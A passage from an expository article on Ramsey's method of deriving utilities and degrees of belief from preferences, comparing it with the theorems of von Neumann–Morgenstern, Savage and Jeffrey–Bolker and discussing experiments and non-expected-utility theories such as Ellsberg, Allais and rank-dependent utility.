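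| 8. Betweenness | The agent likes a at least as much as b exactly when every gamble between equally good versions of them ranks no higher than a and no lower than b. | Taken for granted |
| 9. Equivalent outcome | For every gamble there is an equally good outcome. | Perhaps continuity |

The theorem omits Ramsey's midpoint axiom because condition 9 serves the same purpose. The midpoint of a and b is an outcome as good as an even-odds gamble between them.

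If an agent's preferences meet the nine conditions, there is a function des that assigns a utility to every outcome and gamble. She likes one option at least as much as another exactly when its utility is at least as high, and the ordering of steps matches the ordering of differences in utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Conditions 1 to 7 make the outcomes an algebraic difference structure, the arrangement of steps that guarantees a numerical scale. The proof relies mostly on matching and substitution. For example, we use them to show that reversing two steps reverses their order. Suppose the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c, so that she likes (a if P; d if not) at least as much as (b if Q; c if not). By the matching condition, there are possible gambles with versions of these prizes on the opposite sides, and by substitution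 these gambles are as good as the originals. So she likes a gamble that gives d if its proposition is true and a if it is false at least as much as one that gives c if true and b if false. By definition, the step from c to d is then at least as large as the step from a to b. Conditions 8 and 9 extend the scale from outcomes to gambles.

### Degrees of belief that need not be probabilities

To get degrees of belief, Elliott adds the independence condition, under which the degree of belief in P, bel(P), is the same whichever gamble on P is used to calculate it. There is then a unique function bel, with values from 0 to 1, such that the utility of every two-prize gamble equals its expected utility calculated with bel.

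These degrees of belief need not be probabilities. The three-horse race showed that they can fail to be additive even if we require monotonicity and ignore the order in which the prizes are described. If we require monotonicity and let every set of worlds count as a proposition, bel is a *capacity*.

Elliott counts this as an advantage, since ordinary people's beliefs probably break the laws of probability and a measurement method should be able to record that. His theorem also doesn't restrict how the agent ranks gambles with three or more prizes, so she can be quite irrational about complicated choices and still have measurable beliefs.

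Ramsey would have seen a drawback in Elliott's theorem, which doesn't by itself support his claim that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief. But we could combine the repair with Ramsey's three-part gambles. His derivation of the laws uses prizes that already include their conditions, so it needs no neutral propositions beyond those used to build the utility scale.

### What the matching condition costs

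The theorem still depends on a strong assumption about what exists. When a and b are the same outcome, condition 2 implies that for every outcome there is another that is equally good and differs from it over some half-probability proposition.

Elliott defends the condition by imagining a fair coin tossed long ago and far away. It landed heads, nobody had bet on it or paid attention, and it had no effect on history. A world just like this one except that the coin landed tails will be equally good for almost anyone. If a world has no coins, or people there care about them, we can usually find another even-odds event.

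This requires less than the old defence of neutral propositions, though it sounds similar. A neutral proposition must make no difference to *any* outcome that leaves it open. Under the matching condition, a proposition may matter a great deal in most worlds, provided that for each pair of values some proposition and some suitable versions of the outcomes are available. The woman's football match can therefore be used as such a proposition, even though it nearly always matters to her.

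Ramsey already assumed more than this when he derived the laws of probability. He supposed that, for every proposition and every value, there is a world with that value where the proposition is true and another where it is false. Given one half-probability proposition, the matching condition follows from this assumption, so Ramsey could have built his utility scale without neutral propositions or any new assumption about worlds. The matching condition also avoids the trouble with propositions that describe a single world completely, because it concerns only some half-probability propositions, and we can choose suitable ones.

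But a rational person could still violate it. She might care a little about everything, including coins tossed long ago, so that no two worlds are equally good for her. Then no prize has an exact match, and the repaired test can't be run. She might still have near matches. If a and b have utilities of 1 and 0, and each substitute is within 0.01 of the original, then an indifferent agent's degree of belief is within 0.005 of one half. But the observer can't tell how near the matches are until they have a utility scale. Elliott thinks such cases are rare, and expects that a weaker theorem could handle isolated failures by leaving some utilities and degrees of belief undefined or confined to a range.

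There are also practical problems. Nobody can describe a complete world, let alone compare two. The theorem also holds if the prizes are less specific propositions, such as a wet day in the mountains with a friend, but each prize must still specify whether the proposition at stake is true, and the agent must recognise that it does. If she fails to notice that a prize already includes rain, she may value it differently when somebody mentions the rain separately.

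### Sobel's alternative

Sobel proposed a smaller change to Ramsey's system. A comparison of two differences involves only four outcomes, so the proposition in the gambles needs to be neutral only towards those four. He assumed that for any four worlds there is some proposition that the agent believes to degree one half and that is neutral towards each of them, rather than one proposition that is neutral towards everything. The coin works for four ordinary outings, and we can use a die for a day on which the woman has staked £50 on the coin.

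This answers the worry about bets that Sobel raised. Elliott objects that Sobel's definition of relative neutrality still presupposes logical atomism, and that we need no definition of neutrality once we allow equally good substitutes. Elliott's assumption also concerns pairs of outcomes instead of sets of four. To compare the step from b to a with the step from d to c, he needs one proposition that fits a and d and another, possibly different, that fits b and c. Sobel's version has a practical advantage, because the observer can offer the same prizes in both gambles without first finding substitutes.

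### A finite version

The 2017 theorem requires infinitely many outcomes, since condition 9 provides a midpoint between any two that differ in value. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) gives a version for finite sets of outcomes and propositions. In this version, a gamble can be exactly as good as an even-odds gamble between two outcomes, instead of having to be exactly as good as a single outcome.

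One of the new conditions needs a small correction. It requires that every outcome have a gamble that yields it whether P is true or false. But under another condition, the prize won if P is true must include P's truth, and the prize won if P is false must include P's falsity. No possible outcome can include both. Elliott notes the remedy, which is to let the agent compare sure outcomes directly, as Ramsey did.

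He also explains what we can still learn when there are too few outcomes for an exact measurement. Suppose the five outings are the only outcomes, and the woman likes (M if P; H if not) more than the city but less than the seaside. Then bel(P) is between 0.5 and 0.75. An even-odds gamble between the city and the seaside is worth 0.625, so comparing it with the gamble on P halves the range. Such comparisons also help with Neth's agent, for whom every outcome is either GOOD or BAD. We can't measure her degree of belief exactly, but if she prefers a gamble on P to an even-odds gamble with the same two values, we know she thinks P more likely than not.

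Few other philosophers have taken up the repair. In May 2026 the Scopus database listed five citations of Elliott's 2017 article. Neth criticizes Ramsey's expected-utility rule and fine gradations of value, and the 2017 theorem retains both for two-prize gambles.

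## How the theorem differs from those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey

Ramsey derived utilities first and then degrees of belief, and Elliott's repaired theorem keeps that order. The theorems that later shaped economics and statistics use other methods. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated probabilities as known and derived only utilities. Leonard Savage derived probabilities before utilities, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker did not use gambles.

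### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: known chances

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theory, the agent chooses among *lotteries*, gambles whose prizes have objective probabilities, like those of a fair roulette wheel. To find the woman's utility for the seaside, we set the mountains at 1 and home at 0, then vary the chance of the mountains in a lottery between the two until she is indifferent between the lottery and the seaside. If that happens at 75%, the seaside has a utility of 0.75. The method assumes that her degrees of belief match the wheel's chances, so it will give the wrong utility if she suspects that the wheel is rigged.

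*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five axioms. Completeness and transitivity also appear in Ramsey's theorem. *Continuity* serves the same purpose as the Archimedean axiom. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B. *Reduction* requires that she care only about the overall chance of each prize, not how many draws it takes to determine the prize.

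The fifth is the *independence axiom*. If she likes A at least as much as B, she must like a lottery that gives her A with probability x, and otherwise C, at least as much as one that gives her B with probability x, and otherwise C. For example, suppose she prefers the seaside to the city, and a raffle gives her a 30% chance of a day out and otherwise leaves her at home. She should want the day out to be at the seaside, because the 70% chance of staying at home is the same either way.

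To see why this axiom bears most of the weight, take a lottery with a 40% chance of the seaside and a 60% chance of the city. She likes the seaside exactly as much as a 75% chance of the mountains, and the city exactly as much as a 50% chance of them (with home as the other prize in both cases). Independence lets us replace each prize with its equivalent, and reduction lets us add up the chances of ending up in the mountains:

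0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

So she likes the lottery as much as a 60% chance of the mountains, and its expected utility is also 0.6. Without the independence axiom, replacing the seaside with a lottery she likes equally might change how much she values the whole lottery.

The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are unique except for their zero and unit, as in Ramsey's. But their theorem doesn't derive beliefs from preferences, and it doesn't cover the walk to the station, because nobody has given the woman an objective probability that the early train will run.

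### Savage: probability first

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*. An act assigns a consequence to every *state*, where a state settles everything the agent is uncertain about. Walking to the station is the act that gives the woman the mountains in every state where the train runs and a day at home in every other state.

Savage starts by finding out which events she thinks more likely. If she prefers (M if P; H if not) to (M if Q; H if not), she would rather stake the mountains on P, so she must think P more likely than Q. One of his postulates requires her to favor the same event for any other pair of prizes. As *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* (1990) explains, this yields a ranking of events by likelihood.

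We can use a coin to turn the ranking into numbers. Suppose she thinks all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses are equally likely. She would rather stake the mountains on rain than on any 767 of the sequences, but would rather stake them on any 769 than on rain. Her degree of belief in rain is then between 767/1024 and 769/1024, or about 0.75. More tosses give a narrower range. Savage assumed that she can always divide the states finely enough to keep narrowing it, so there must be infinitely many states.

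The counting works only if likelihoods add up, and for this Savage relied on the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, her preference between them must not depend on what those consequences are. Consider these two acts:

- the garden if it stays dry; if it rains, the mountains if the train runs and home if it doesn't
- the garden if it stays dry; the seaside if it rains

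She is 0.5 confident of the train if it rains, so on a wet day the first act is worth 0.5 to her and the second 0.75. She therefore prefers the second. If we replace the garden with the mountains in both acts, she must still prefer the second, because the two acts still have the same consequence on a dry day. Likewise, if she thinks P more likely than Q, and E is incompatible with both, she must think "P or E" more likely than "Q or E", because the acts that stake the mountains on these two events have the same consequence if E is true.

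Ramsey assumed something similar when he measured conditional belief, since both of his options gave the agent the same prize if P was false. But Savage made the principle an explicit condition on preference. Bradley thinks the principle, unlike Ramsey's axiom on transitive differences, can seem plausible to people who don't already accept expected utility.

Once the events have numerical probabilities, each act works like a lottery, and Savage could find the utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) point out that his proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

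This order has an advantage for an agent like Neth's, who regards every outcome as either GOOD or BAD. Savage needs only two consequences that differ in value, so he can measure her beliefs to any precision if there are enough states. Chew and Sagi describe Savage's theory as a departure from Ramsey's reliance on neutral events.

Savage's acts are also more general than two-prize gambles. Elliott calls Ramsey's framework "grossly inadequate" as a complete theory of decision, since most real options have more than two or three possible results. But he argues that a theory of measurement can leave most options out. Bradley considers Ramsey's prospects roughly equivalent to Savage's acts. We could build complicated acts from gambles whose prizes are further gambles, but Ramsey's axioms include no rule for ranking such gambles.

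### Constant acts, and a version with finitely many states

In Savage's theory the woman chooses only among acts, so Savage has to define what it means for her to prefer one consequence to another. He uses *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. She prefers the mountains to the city if she prefers the constant act that gives her the mountains to the one that gives her the city.

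This is harmless if a consequence can occur in any state, but "a dry day in the mountains" cannot occur in a state where it rains, so a constant act with this consequence is impossible. Elliott explains that consequences in Savage's framework must therefore be logically independent of states. As a result, the theorem assigns no degrees of belief to propositions about consequences or about which act the agent will choose. Some philosophers welcome this because they think people shouldn't assign probabilities to acts they are still deliberating about, but Elliott regards it as a defect.

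The need for infinitely many states is easier to remove. Gul (1992), in *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states*, derived expected utility for a finite set of states from continuity and a version of the independence axiom. That axiom requires mixing two acts, which is easy with lotteries but less obvious without known chances. Gul mixes the acts one state at a time, using bets on a single event, as Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues describe in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*.

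Suppose the event is a coin toss that the woman thinks is as likely to land heads as tails, and we want to mix (M if it rains; H if not) with (C if it rains; M if not). If it rains, the two acts give her the mountains and the city, and she likes an even-odds gamble between them as much as the seaside. If it stays dry, they give her home and the mountains, and she likes an even-odds gamble between them as much as the city. So the mixture is (S if it rains; C if not). If her degree of belief in rain is 0.75, the two original acts are worth 0.75 and 0.625, and the mixture is worth 0.6875, halfway between them.

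Independence then requires that if she likes one act at least as much as another, she still does after we mix both with the same third act. Ramsey's even-odds proposition serves the same purpose here as a roulette wheel, and two kinds of weather are enough. This requires a richer set of consequences, since the observer must always be able to find one that she likes exactly as much as the bet. Fishburn notes that Suppes had already combined Savage's acts with a neutral proposition in 1956.

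Ghirardato and colleagues show that the event need not even be an even-odds one. Let E be any event with a degree of belief p strictly between 0 and 1, and let z be an outcome ranked between x and y. Suppose the agent is indifferent between (x if E; y if not) and a bet with these two prizes:

- if E is true, an outcome as good as (x if E; z if not)
- if E is false, an outcome as good as (z if E; y if not)

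Writing x, y and z for the utilities as well, we get

px + (1 − p)y = p²x + 2p(1 − p)z + (1 − p)²y,

which simplifies to z = (x + y)/2. So z is the midpoint whatever p is.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences about news

In Jeffrey's theory, which uses mathematics developed by Bolker, a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they were true, rather than choosing between gambles. Fishburn calls such theories "mono-set" because beliefs and desires have the same objects.

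The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it might be true:

des(P) = bel(Q given P) × des(P and Q) + bel(not-Q given P) × des(P and not-Q).

Suppose she learns that she will spend Saturday in the mountains, where a wet day has a utility of 0.5 and a dry day has a utility of 1. If she is 0.75 confident of rain there, the news has a utility of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

These averages also show how likely she thinks propositions are relative to each other. Let A and B be equally good pieces of news that cannot both be true, and let C be worse news, incompatible with both. If she likes "A or C" as much as "B or C", she must think A and B equally likely, because otherwise the likelier one would raise the average more. Jeffrey and Bolker assume that this test gives the same answer for every suitable C, and that she can always divide a proposition with positive probability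 into more specific ones.

The test compares the likelihoods of *equally good* propositions. When propositions differ in desirability, news rankings may not settle which is likelier. Suppose the woman's sister has secretly planned her Saturday, and will take her to the mountains, take her to the city or leave her at home. Here are two descriptions of her state of mind:

| News | Belief, first description | Utility, first description | Belief, second description | Utility, second description |
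|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Mountains or city | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.86 |
| City | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Mountains or home | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| City or home | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Home | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Under both descriptions, she ranks the news in the same order, with the city tied with "mountains or home". But under the first she thinks the mountains and home are equally likely, and under the second she thinks the mountains are three times as likely as home.

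In general, if bel and des fit her ranking, so do

bel′ = bel × (s × des + t) and des′ = (k × des + m)/(s × des + t),

provided that s × des + t is positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, and that kt − ms is positive. The second description uses k = 1.5, m = 0, s = 1 and t = 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that these changes apply to belief and utility as a pair, so we cannot alter one and leave the other alone.

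If utilities have no upper or lower limit, s must be 0, since otherwise s × des + t would be negative for some proposition. The degrees of belief are then unique. Ramsey's fourth-outcome axiom already rules out such limits.

Jeffrey's rule can also rank acts differently from Savage's, because it weights results by their probability *given* the act. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. If she is 90% likely to have predicted either choice correctly, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility, Jeffrey's rule assigns 900,000 to taking the closed box alone and 101,000 to taking both. Savage's rule assigns 1,000 more to taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking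 both adds $1,000 whatever they are.

We can now set the four theorems side by side:

| Theorem | What goes in | What comes out | What remains arbitrary | Assumptions that bear the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Preferences among outcomes and gambles | Utility, then belief | Zero and unit of utility | A neutral half-probability proposition and plenty of outcomes |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries with known chances | Utility | Zero and unit of utility | Independence |
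| Savage | Preferences among acts | Belief, then utility | Zero and unit of utility | The sure-thing principle, and utilities that are the same in every state |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Preferences among propositions | Belief and utility together | A family of belief–utility pairs | The equal-likelihood test and endlessly divisible propositions |

### Hot chocolate on a cold day

Savage assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which is often false. Bradley's example is hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening but sickly in summer heat. An outcome has *state-dependent utility* if its utility varies with the circumstances.

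Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that tomorrow will be cold or hot. A cup of hot chocolate is worth 3 units to her on a cold day and 1 unit on a hot one, each further cup is worth as much as the first, and she doesn't otherwise care about the temperature. An act that gives her x cups if it is cold and y cups if it is hot is worth

0.5 × 3x + 0.5 × y = 2 × (0.75x + 0.25y).

Doubling every value makes no difference to her preferences. She therefore chooses exactly like someone who gets 1 unit from a cup in any weather and is 0.75 confident of a cold day. She prefers more cups to fewer in both states, so her choices don't reveal that the weather affects how much she values a cup. With enough coin tosses to divide up the states, she can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and his method will put her belief in a cold day at 0.75 instead of her actual 0.5.

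Savage's uniqueness result is still correct, because 0.75 is the only degree of belief that fits her choices *if a cup is worth the same in every state*. Without that condition, any degree of belief q between 0 and 1 will fit, provided a cup is worth 0.75/q on a cold day and 0.25/(1 − q) on a hot one.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed this problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). It can arise even when the value of the prizes doesn't seem to depend on the state, as with currencies. Suppose a pound will buy €1.50 tomorrow if the pound is strong and €1 if it is weak, and someone is indifferent between winning £1 if it is strong and £1 if it is weak. If we assume that a pound is worth the same to her in both states, she believes to degree 0.5 that it will be strong. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to her in both states, her degree of belief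 is 0.4, because the two bets pay €1.50 if the pound is strong and €1 if it is weak. Her preferences are the same under both assumptions, so they don't determine which currency's value we should hold constant.

The obvious remedy is to treat "a cup on a cold day" and "a cup on a hot day" as different consequences, but this deprives Savage of his constant acts, since nobody can have a cup on a cold day when it is hot. Bradley says that the many attempts to solve the problem within Savage's framework all complicate the framework and add stronger assumptions.

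Ramsey can use the remedy because his prizes already include the conditions under which the agent receives them. On his scale, a cup on a cold day has a utility of 3, and no cup on a hot day has a utility of 0. The gamble that gives her a cup if it is cold and none if it is hot has a utility of 1.5, so her degree of belief in a cold day correctly comes out as 1.5/3, or 0.5. Ramsey has to rule out state-dependence only for the neutral proposition he uses to build the scale. Bradley thinks this is a minor requirement for an idealised theory, and Elliott's repair removes it.

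Ramsey gets the right answer by treating the weather as a prize, but his method has a drawback of its own. To find that a cup is worth three times as much on a cold day, the observer has to ask the woman to compare cold days with hot ones. She might be indifferent, for instance, between one cup on a cold day and three cups on a hot day. Choosing between Savage's acts never requires such a comparison, because the weather will be the same whichever act she chooses.

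### Offering someone the weather

Jeffrey objected to this. Ramsey had complained that proposing a bet may alter the opinion it is meant to measure, and Jeffrey argued that Ramsey's own method has the same fault. If an observer offers the woman a gamble that makes Saturday wet if a coin lands heads and dry if it lands tails, she can take the offer seriously only if she believes the observer can control the weather. Her confidence in rain should then fall from 0.75 to 0.5, the probability of heads.

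*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a stranger example, a choice between peace in Syria for certain and a gamble that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone who believed she faced this choice could conclude that one of these outcomes was about to come true. The book therefore distinguishes what a person would choose if offered the options from how she ranks them given her present beliefs. Ramsey's method requires the ranking, but an actual offer may reveal only the choice.

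Bradley replies that the woman need not believe in the observer's powers. She can choose *as if* the gambles would pay out as advertised, or say which she would prefer if they were reliable. Her beliefs about the actual weather can then stay the same.

Bradley accepts that his version of Ramsey's method depends on introspection. He remarks that a method based only on observed choices applies to earthworms as well as to philosophers, since its subjects need no concept of preference. His version applies only to subjects who can understand a hypothetical question and judge what they would prefer. A behaviourist would find this unacceptable, but Bradley sees no reason why Ramsey should. Ramsey rejected the idea that people can discover their degrees of belief by looking inward, but the method doesn't require this. The subject reports only which option she prefers, and her degrees of belief are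 derived from her preferences using the theorem. Ramsey also described our judgements about the strength of our beliefs as judgements about how we would act in hypothetical circumstances, and presumably we make those by introspection too.

The reply seems successful, although it gives up some of the security that Ramsey wanted from choices, because nobody can check the woman's answers by offering her the weather. Jeffrey's objection may also be less damaging than it first appears. The observer needs the impossible gambles to construct the utility scale, which depends on her belief about the coin and her utilities for fully described days. Her confidence in rain affects neither. When the observer measures that confidence, the prizes can be outings, which an ordinary person can provide. The coin is a weaker point, since a woman who believed that someone could control the weather might well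 wonder whether he could control the coin too.

Jeffrey's method avoids impossible gambles but still relies on introspection. Elliott points out that most propositions in Jeffrey's ranking are not things anyone could choose to make true. To learn whether the woman would rather hear that it will rain or that the train has broken down, we usually have to ask her.

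## What happens when people do not maximise expected utility

Ramsey's method works only if the agent chooses by expected utility. He thought people came close enough to this for the method to be useful, but he never tried it on anyone. Davidson and Suppes did so in the first half of 1954, together with the psychologist Sidney Siegel.

### A die marked ZOJ and ZEJ

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee had already measured people's utility for money in 1948–49 by asking them to accept or refuse bets. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes thought they could improve on this method in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955). Mosteller and Nogee had assumed that their subjects' degrees of belief matched the true odds, and had not systematically checked that the utilities formed an interval scale. Almost every choice was also between a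 bet and no bet, so a liking or dislike of gambling would have distorted the results.

The nineteen subjects in the new experiment were male Stanford students who had come to do odd jobs for $1 an hour. The experimenters instead offered them $2 to gamble with during a session of about two hours. A student could keep whatever he had at the end, but if he lost everything early, he would have to spend the remaining time stapling for no pay.

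The experimenters found it surprisingly hard to find a half-probability proposition. They tried heads against tails, odd against even on a die, and matching against non-matching coins, but most people preferred one side. They eventually had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, hoping that nobody would favour either. Two similar dice carried other syllables, and the experimenters changed dice after every throw so that a run of luck would not make one syllable look promising. All nineteen students passed the exchange test to within a cent. Given a choice between betting on one syllable to win 5¢ or lose 5¢ and betting on the other to win 6¢ or lose 5¢, they chose the bet with the extra cent, whichever syllable it was on.

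To build the scale, the experimenters gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of 1. They looked for the amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. For example, the amount at −3 is the loss that makes (win 6¢ if ZOJ; that loss if not) as good as losing 4¢ for certain, because 1 and −3 average to −1. They found the other amounts by comparing one gamble with another. Since a student always had to choose an option, the experimenters varied a prize in whole cents until he switched, which gave an upper and a lower bound for each amount.

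Each of the four checks located a point on the scale a second time, in a different way. A student passed a check if the new range contained the old one. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all four. Of the others, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

For someone who values every cent equally, the four amounts would be −24¢, −14¢, 16¢ and 26¢. Twelve of the fifteen students did not fit this pattern. For one of them, the amount at 3 was between 11¢ and 12¢, so going from a 6¢ win to that amount was worth as much to him as going from a 4¢ loss to a 6¢ win. Like him, ten students clearly gave extra value to small wins, and nine were clearly cautious about small losses. None clearly did the opposite in either range.

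The scales were also fairly stable. When eight students came back days or weeks later, their new and old ranges overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons and were identical in 23. Moscati (2016), in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, notes that both teams of experimenters took their findings to support expected utility.

But the checks were rather lenient. For a third of the students, the experimenters had to adjust the amount at −3 by a cent or so after a first check failed. They blamed the failure on the student's attitude to gambling, since this was the one amount they had found by comparing a gamble with a sure loss. Errors also accumulated from one amount to the next. One student's amount at −5 could have been anything from −18¢ to −7¢, and wide ranges like this made the checks easier to pass. The experimenters also left out five further checks, all involving a sure amount.

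The method also requires outcomes that are evenly spaced in utility, which are easier to find for money than for other things. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), Davidson and Suppes used a different model to measure the utility of non-monetary prizes. Seven music students gambled for LP records, but many of their choices were intransitive, probably because the records seemed too much alike.

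### Two urns with even odds

The students with the dice soon stopped caring which syllable went with which prize, so the experimenters announced the syllables only just before the throw. We would expect this indifference from Ramsey's interchange axiom, which lets us replace any half-probability proposition with another. But the students knew the same amount about all three dice, whereas in 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case where people know more about one event than the other.

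One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. The woman with the free Saturday can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn, and she gets the mountains (M) if she is right and a day at home (H) if she is wrong. With either urn, she doesn't mind which colour she bets on, so red passes the exchange test, and Ramsey would say that she believes to degree one half that the ball will be red. But like many people, she would rather bet on the first urn.

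Suppose she likes a bet on the first urn as much as the city (C), and a bet on the second only as much as some outcome she ranks below the city. An observer who uses the first urn will conclude that the city is halfway between home and the mountains, while one who uses the second will put the midpoint lower. Her preferences violate the interchange axiom. Elliott's repaired theorem doesn't apply to them either, because his substitution condition also requires the two bets to be equally good.

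We could try to avoid the problem by building the scale with the first urn only. Suppose that a bet on either colour from the second urn is worth 0.4 on that scale. Ramsey's formula then gives 0.4 as her degree of belief that the ball from the second urn is red, and 0.4 that it is black. But the bet on red is also a gamble on black, which gives her home if the ball is black and the mountains if it is red. Applied to this gamble, the formula gives 0.6 for black. Her preferences therefore violate the independence condition, which requires all gambles on a proposition to give the same degree of belief.

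No other probabilities would fit her choices. If she maximises expected utility, her preference for betting on red from the first urn means that her probability for red from the second urn is below one half. Her preference about black means the same for black. But one of the two colours must be drawn, so the two probabilities must add up to one.

### Giving the better prize less weight

Bisection can also fail with a single fair coin. An agent might value every pound equally but be pessimistic about gambles. In any even-odds gamble, she gives the better prize a weight of 0.4 and the worse prize 0.6, whichever side of the coin each is on. Theories of *rank-dependent utility* allow for such agents by letting a prize's weight depend on its rank among the possible prizes.

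She passes the exchange test, because a gamble between £100 and nothing is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = £40 to her whether she wins on heads or on tails. An observer who gives £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1 will then get these results by bisection:

| Even-odds gamble between | Amount she likes exactly as much | Utility the observer assigns |
|---|---|---|
| £100 and £0 | £40 | 0.5 |
| £100 and £40 | £64 | 0.75 |
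| £40 and £0 | £16 | 0.25 |
| £64 and £16 | £35.20 | 0.5 |

The last row contradicts the first, because £40 and £35.20 can't both have a utility of 0.5 when she prefers more money to less. An observer who stopped after three rows would see no contradiction and would wrongly conclude that extra pounds matter less to her the more she has.

Davidson and Suppes dealt with a dislike of suspense by excluding sure outcomes, but that doesn't help here. Let P be the proposition that the coin lands heads. The agent has these two indifferences:

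- She is indifferent between (£100 if P; £0 if not) and (£64 if P; £24 if not), both worth £40 to her. By Ramsey's definition, the step from £64 to £100 equals the step from £0 to £24.
- She is indifferent between (£24 if P; £30 if not) and (£0 if P; £66 if not), both worth £26.40. So the step from £0 to £24 equals the step from £30 to £66.

By the axiom of transitive differences, the step from £64 to £100 should equal the step from £30 to £66, so she should be indifferent between (£100 if P; £30 if not) and (£64 if P; £66 if not). But the first is worth £58 to her and the second £64.80. The definition fails because it compares a change in the better prize with a change in the worse one, and she weights them differently.

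The 1954 experiment would not have detected that she does not maximise expected utility. With exact measurement, she would put the utilities −5, −3, 3 and 5 at −17.33¢, −10.67¢, 16¢ and 26¢. Three of the four checks would then succeed, but the other, which locates the utility of 1 a second time, would give 2.67¢ instead of 6¢. When we work through the experimenters' procedure in whole cents, however, this check gives a range from 0¢ to 6¢, and she passes because the range just includes 6¢.

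One of the checks they left out would have shown that she doesn't maximise expected utility. The whole-cent procedure gives 17¢ as her upper bound for the amount with a utility of 3. If she maximised expected utility, an even chance of winning 17¢ or losing 4¢ would be at least as good as 6¢ for certain, because utilities of 3 and −1 average to 1. But the gamble is worth only 4.4¢ to her. The fifteen successes therefore don't show that those students gave both prizes equal weight. Unequal weights could explain some of their caution about small losses, since her results would make her look cautious there too, but not the extra value that many students gave to small wins.

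### Weights for other probabilities

So far the agent has weights only for even odds. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that covers other probabilities as well. In Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, a function r turns each degree of belief into a *decision weight*. If a is at least as good as b, then

des(a if P; b if not) = des(b) + r(bel(P)) × (des(a) − des(b)).

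The agent starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting a prize at least that good. The function r is continuous and always increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the rule gives expected utility. For our agent, let r(p) = 0.6p + 0.4p², so that r(0.5) = 0.4.

A well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais suggests that some people do choose in this way. It involves two choices:

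- $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utilities can make both choices maximise expected utility. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first choice requires that 0.11 × des($1 million) be greater than 0.10 × des($5 million), and the second requires the reverse.

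The function r allows both. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. The lottery in the first choice is then worth

r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 0.2 = 0.986 + 0.013 = 0.999,

which is slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the 10% chance is worth 0.064 × 1.2, or 0.077, and the 11% chance is worth only 0.071. Whether such preferences are rational is a separate question from whether we can measure the utilities and beliefs behind them.

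Abdellaoui shows that when the chances are known, we can derive rank-dependent utility by replacing von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom with a condition on trade-offs between probabilities and a requirement that the agent prefer better chances of better prizes.

### Making the unknown weight cancel

The trade-off method, which we used earlier to get equal steps without even odds, also works for this agent. Let her choose between gambles on the coin, with £0 and £10 as the reference prizes for tails. We start at £20 and look for an amount x that makes her indifferent between

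(£20 if heads; £10 if tails) and (£x if heads; £0 if tails).

The first gamble is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = £14 to her. The second is worth 0.4x, so x is £35. If we repeat the question with £35 in place of £20, she answers £50, and with £50 she answers £65. The amounts rise in equal steps of £15, as they should for someone who values every pound equally.

The observer doesn't need to know the weight. Each step up in the prize for heads makes up for the same £10 loss on tails, and the same weight multiplies each step, so it cancels just as the unknown degree of belief did.

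This requires the prize for heads to be always the better one or always the worse one. Our earlier outings example broke this condition because we started from home, which is worse than the reference prize, the garden (G). That didn't matter for an agent who maximises expected utility. But if the woman gave the better prize of an even gamble a weight of 0.4, her first answer would be the garden, with a utility of 0.25, and her second would be an outcome with a utility of 0.625. The observer would wrongly treat these two steps as equal.

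Once the observer knows the utilities, they can find the weight with one more question. This agent likes an even chance of £100 or nothing exactly as much as £40, so the weight is 0.4. A fixed dislike of suspense doesn't affect the utilities either, since the observer measures them by comparing two gambles.

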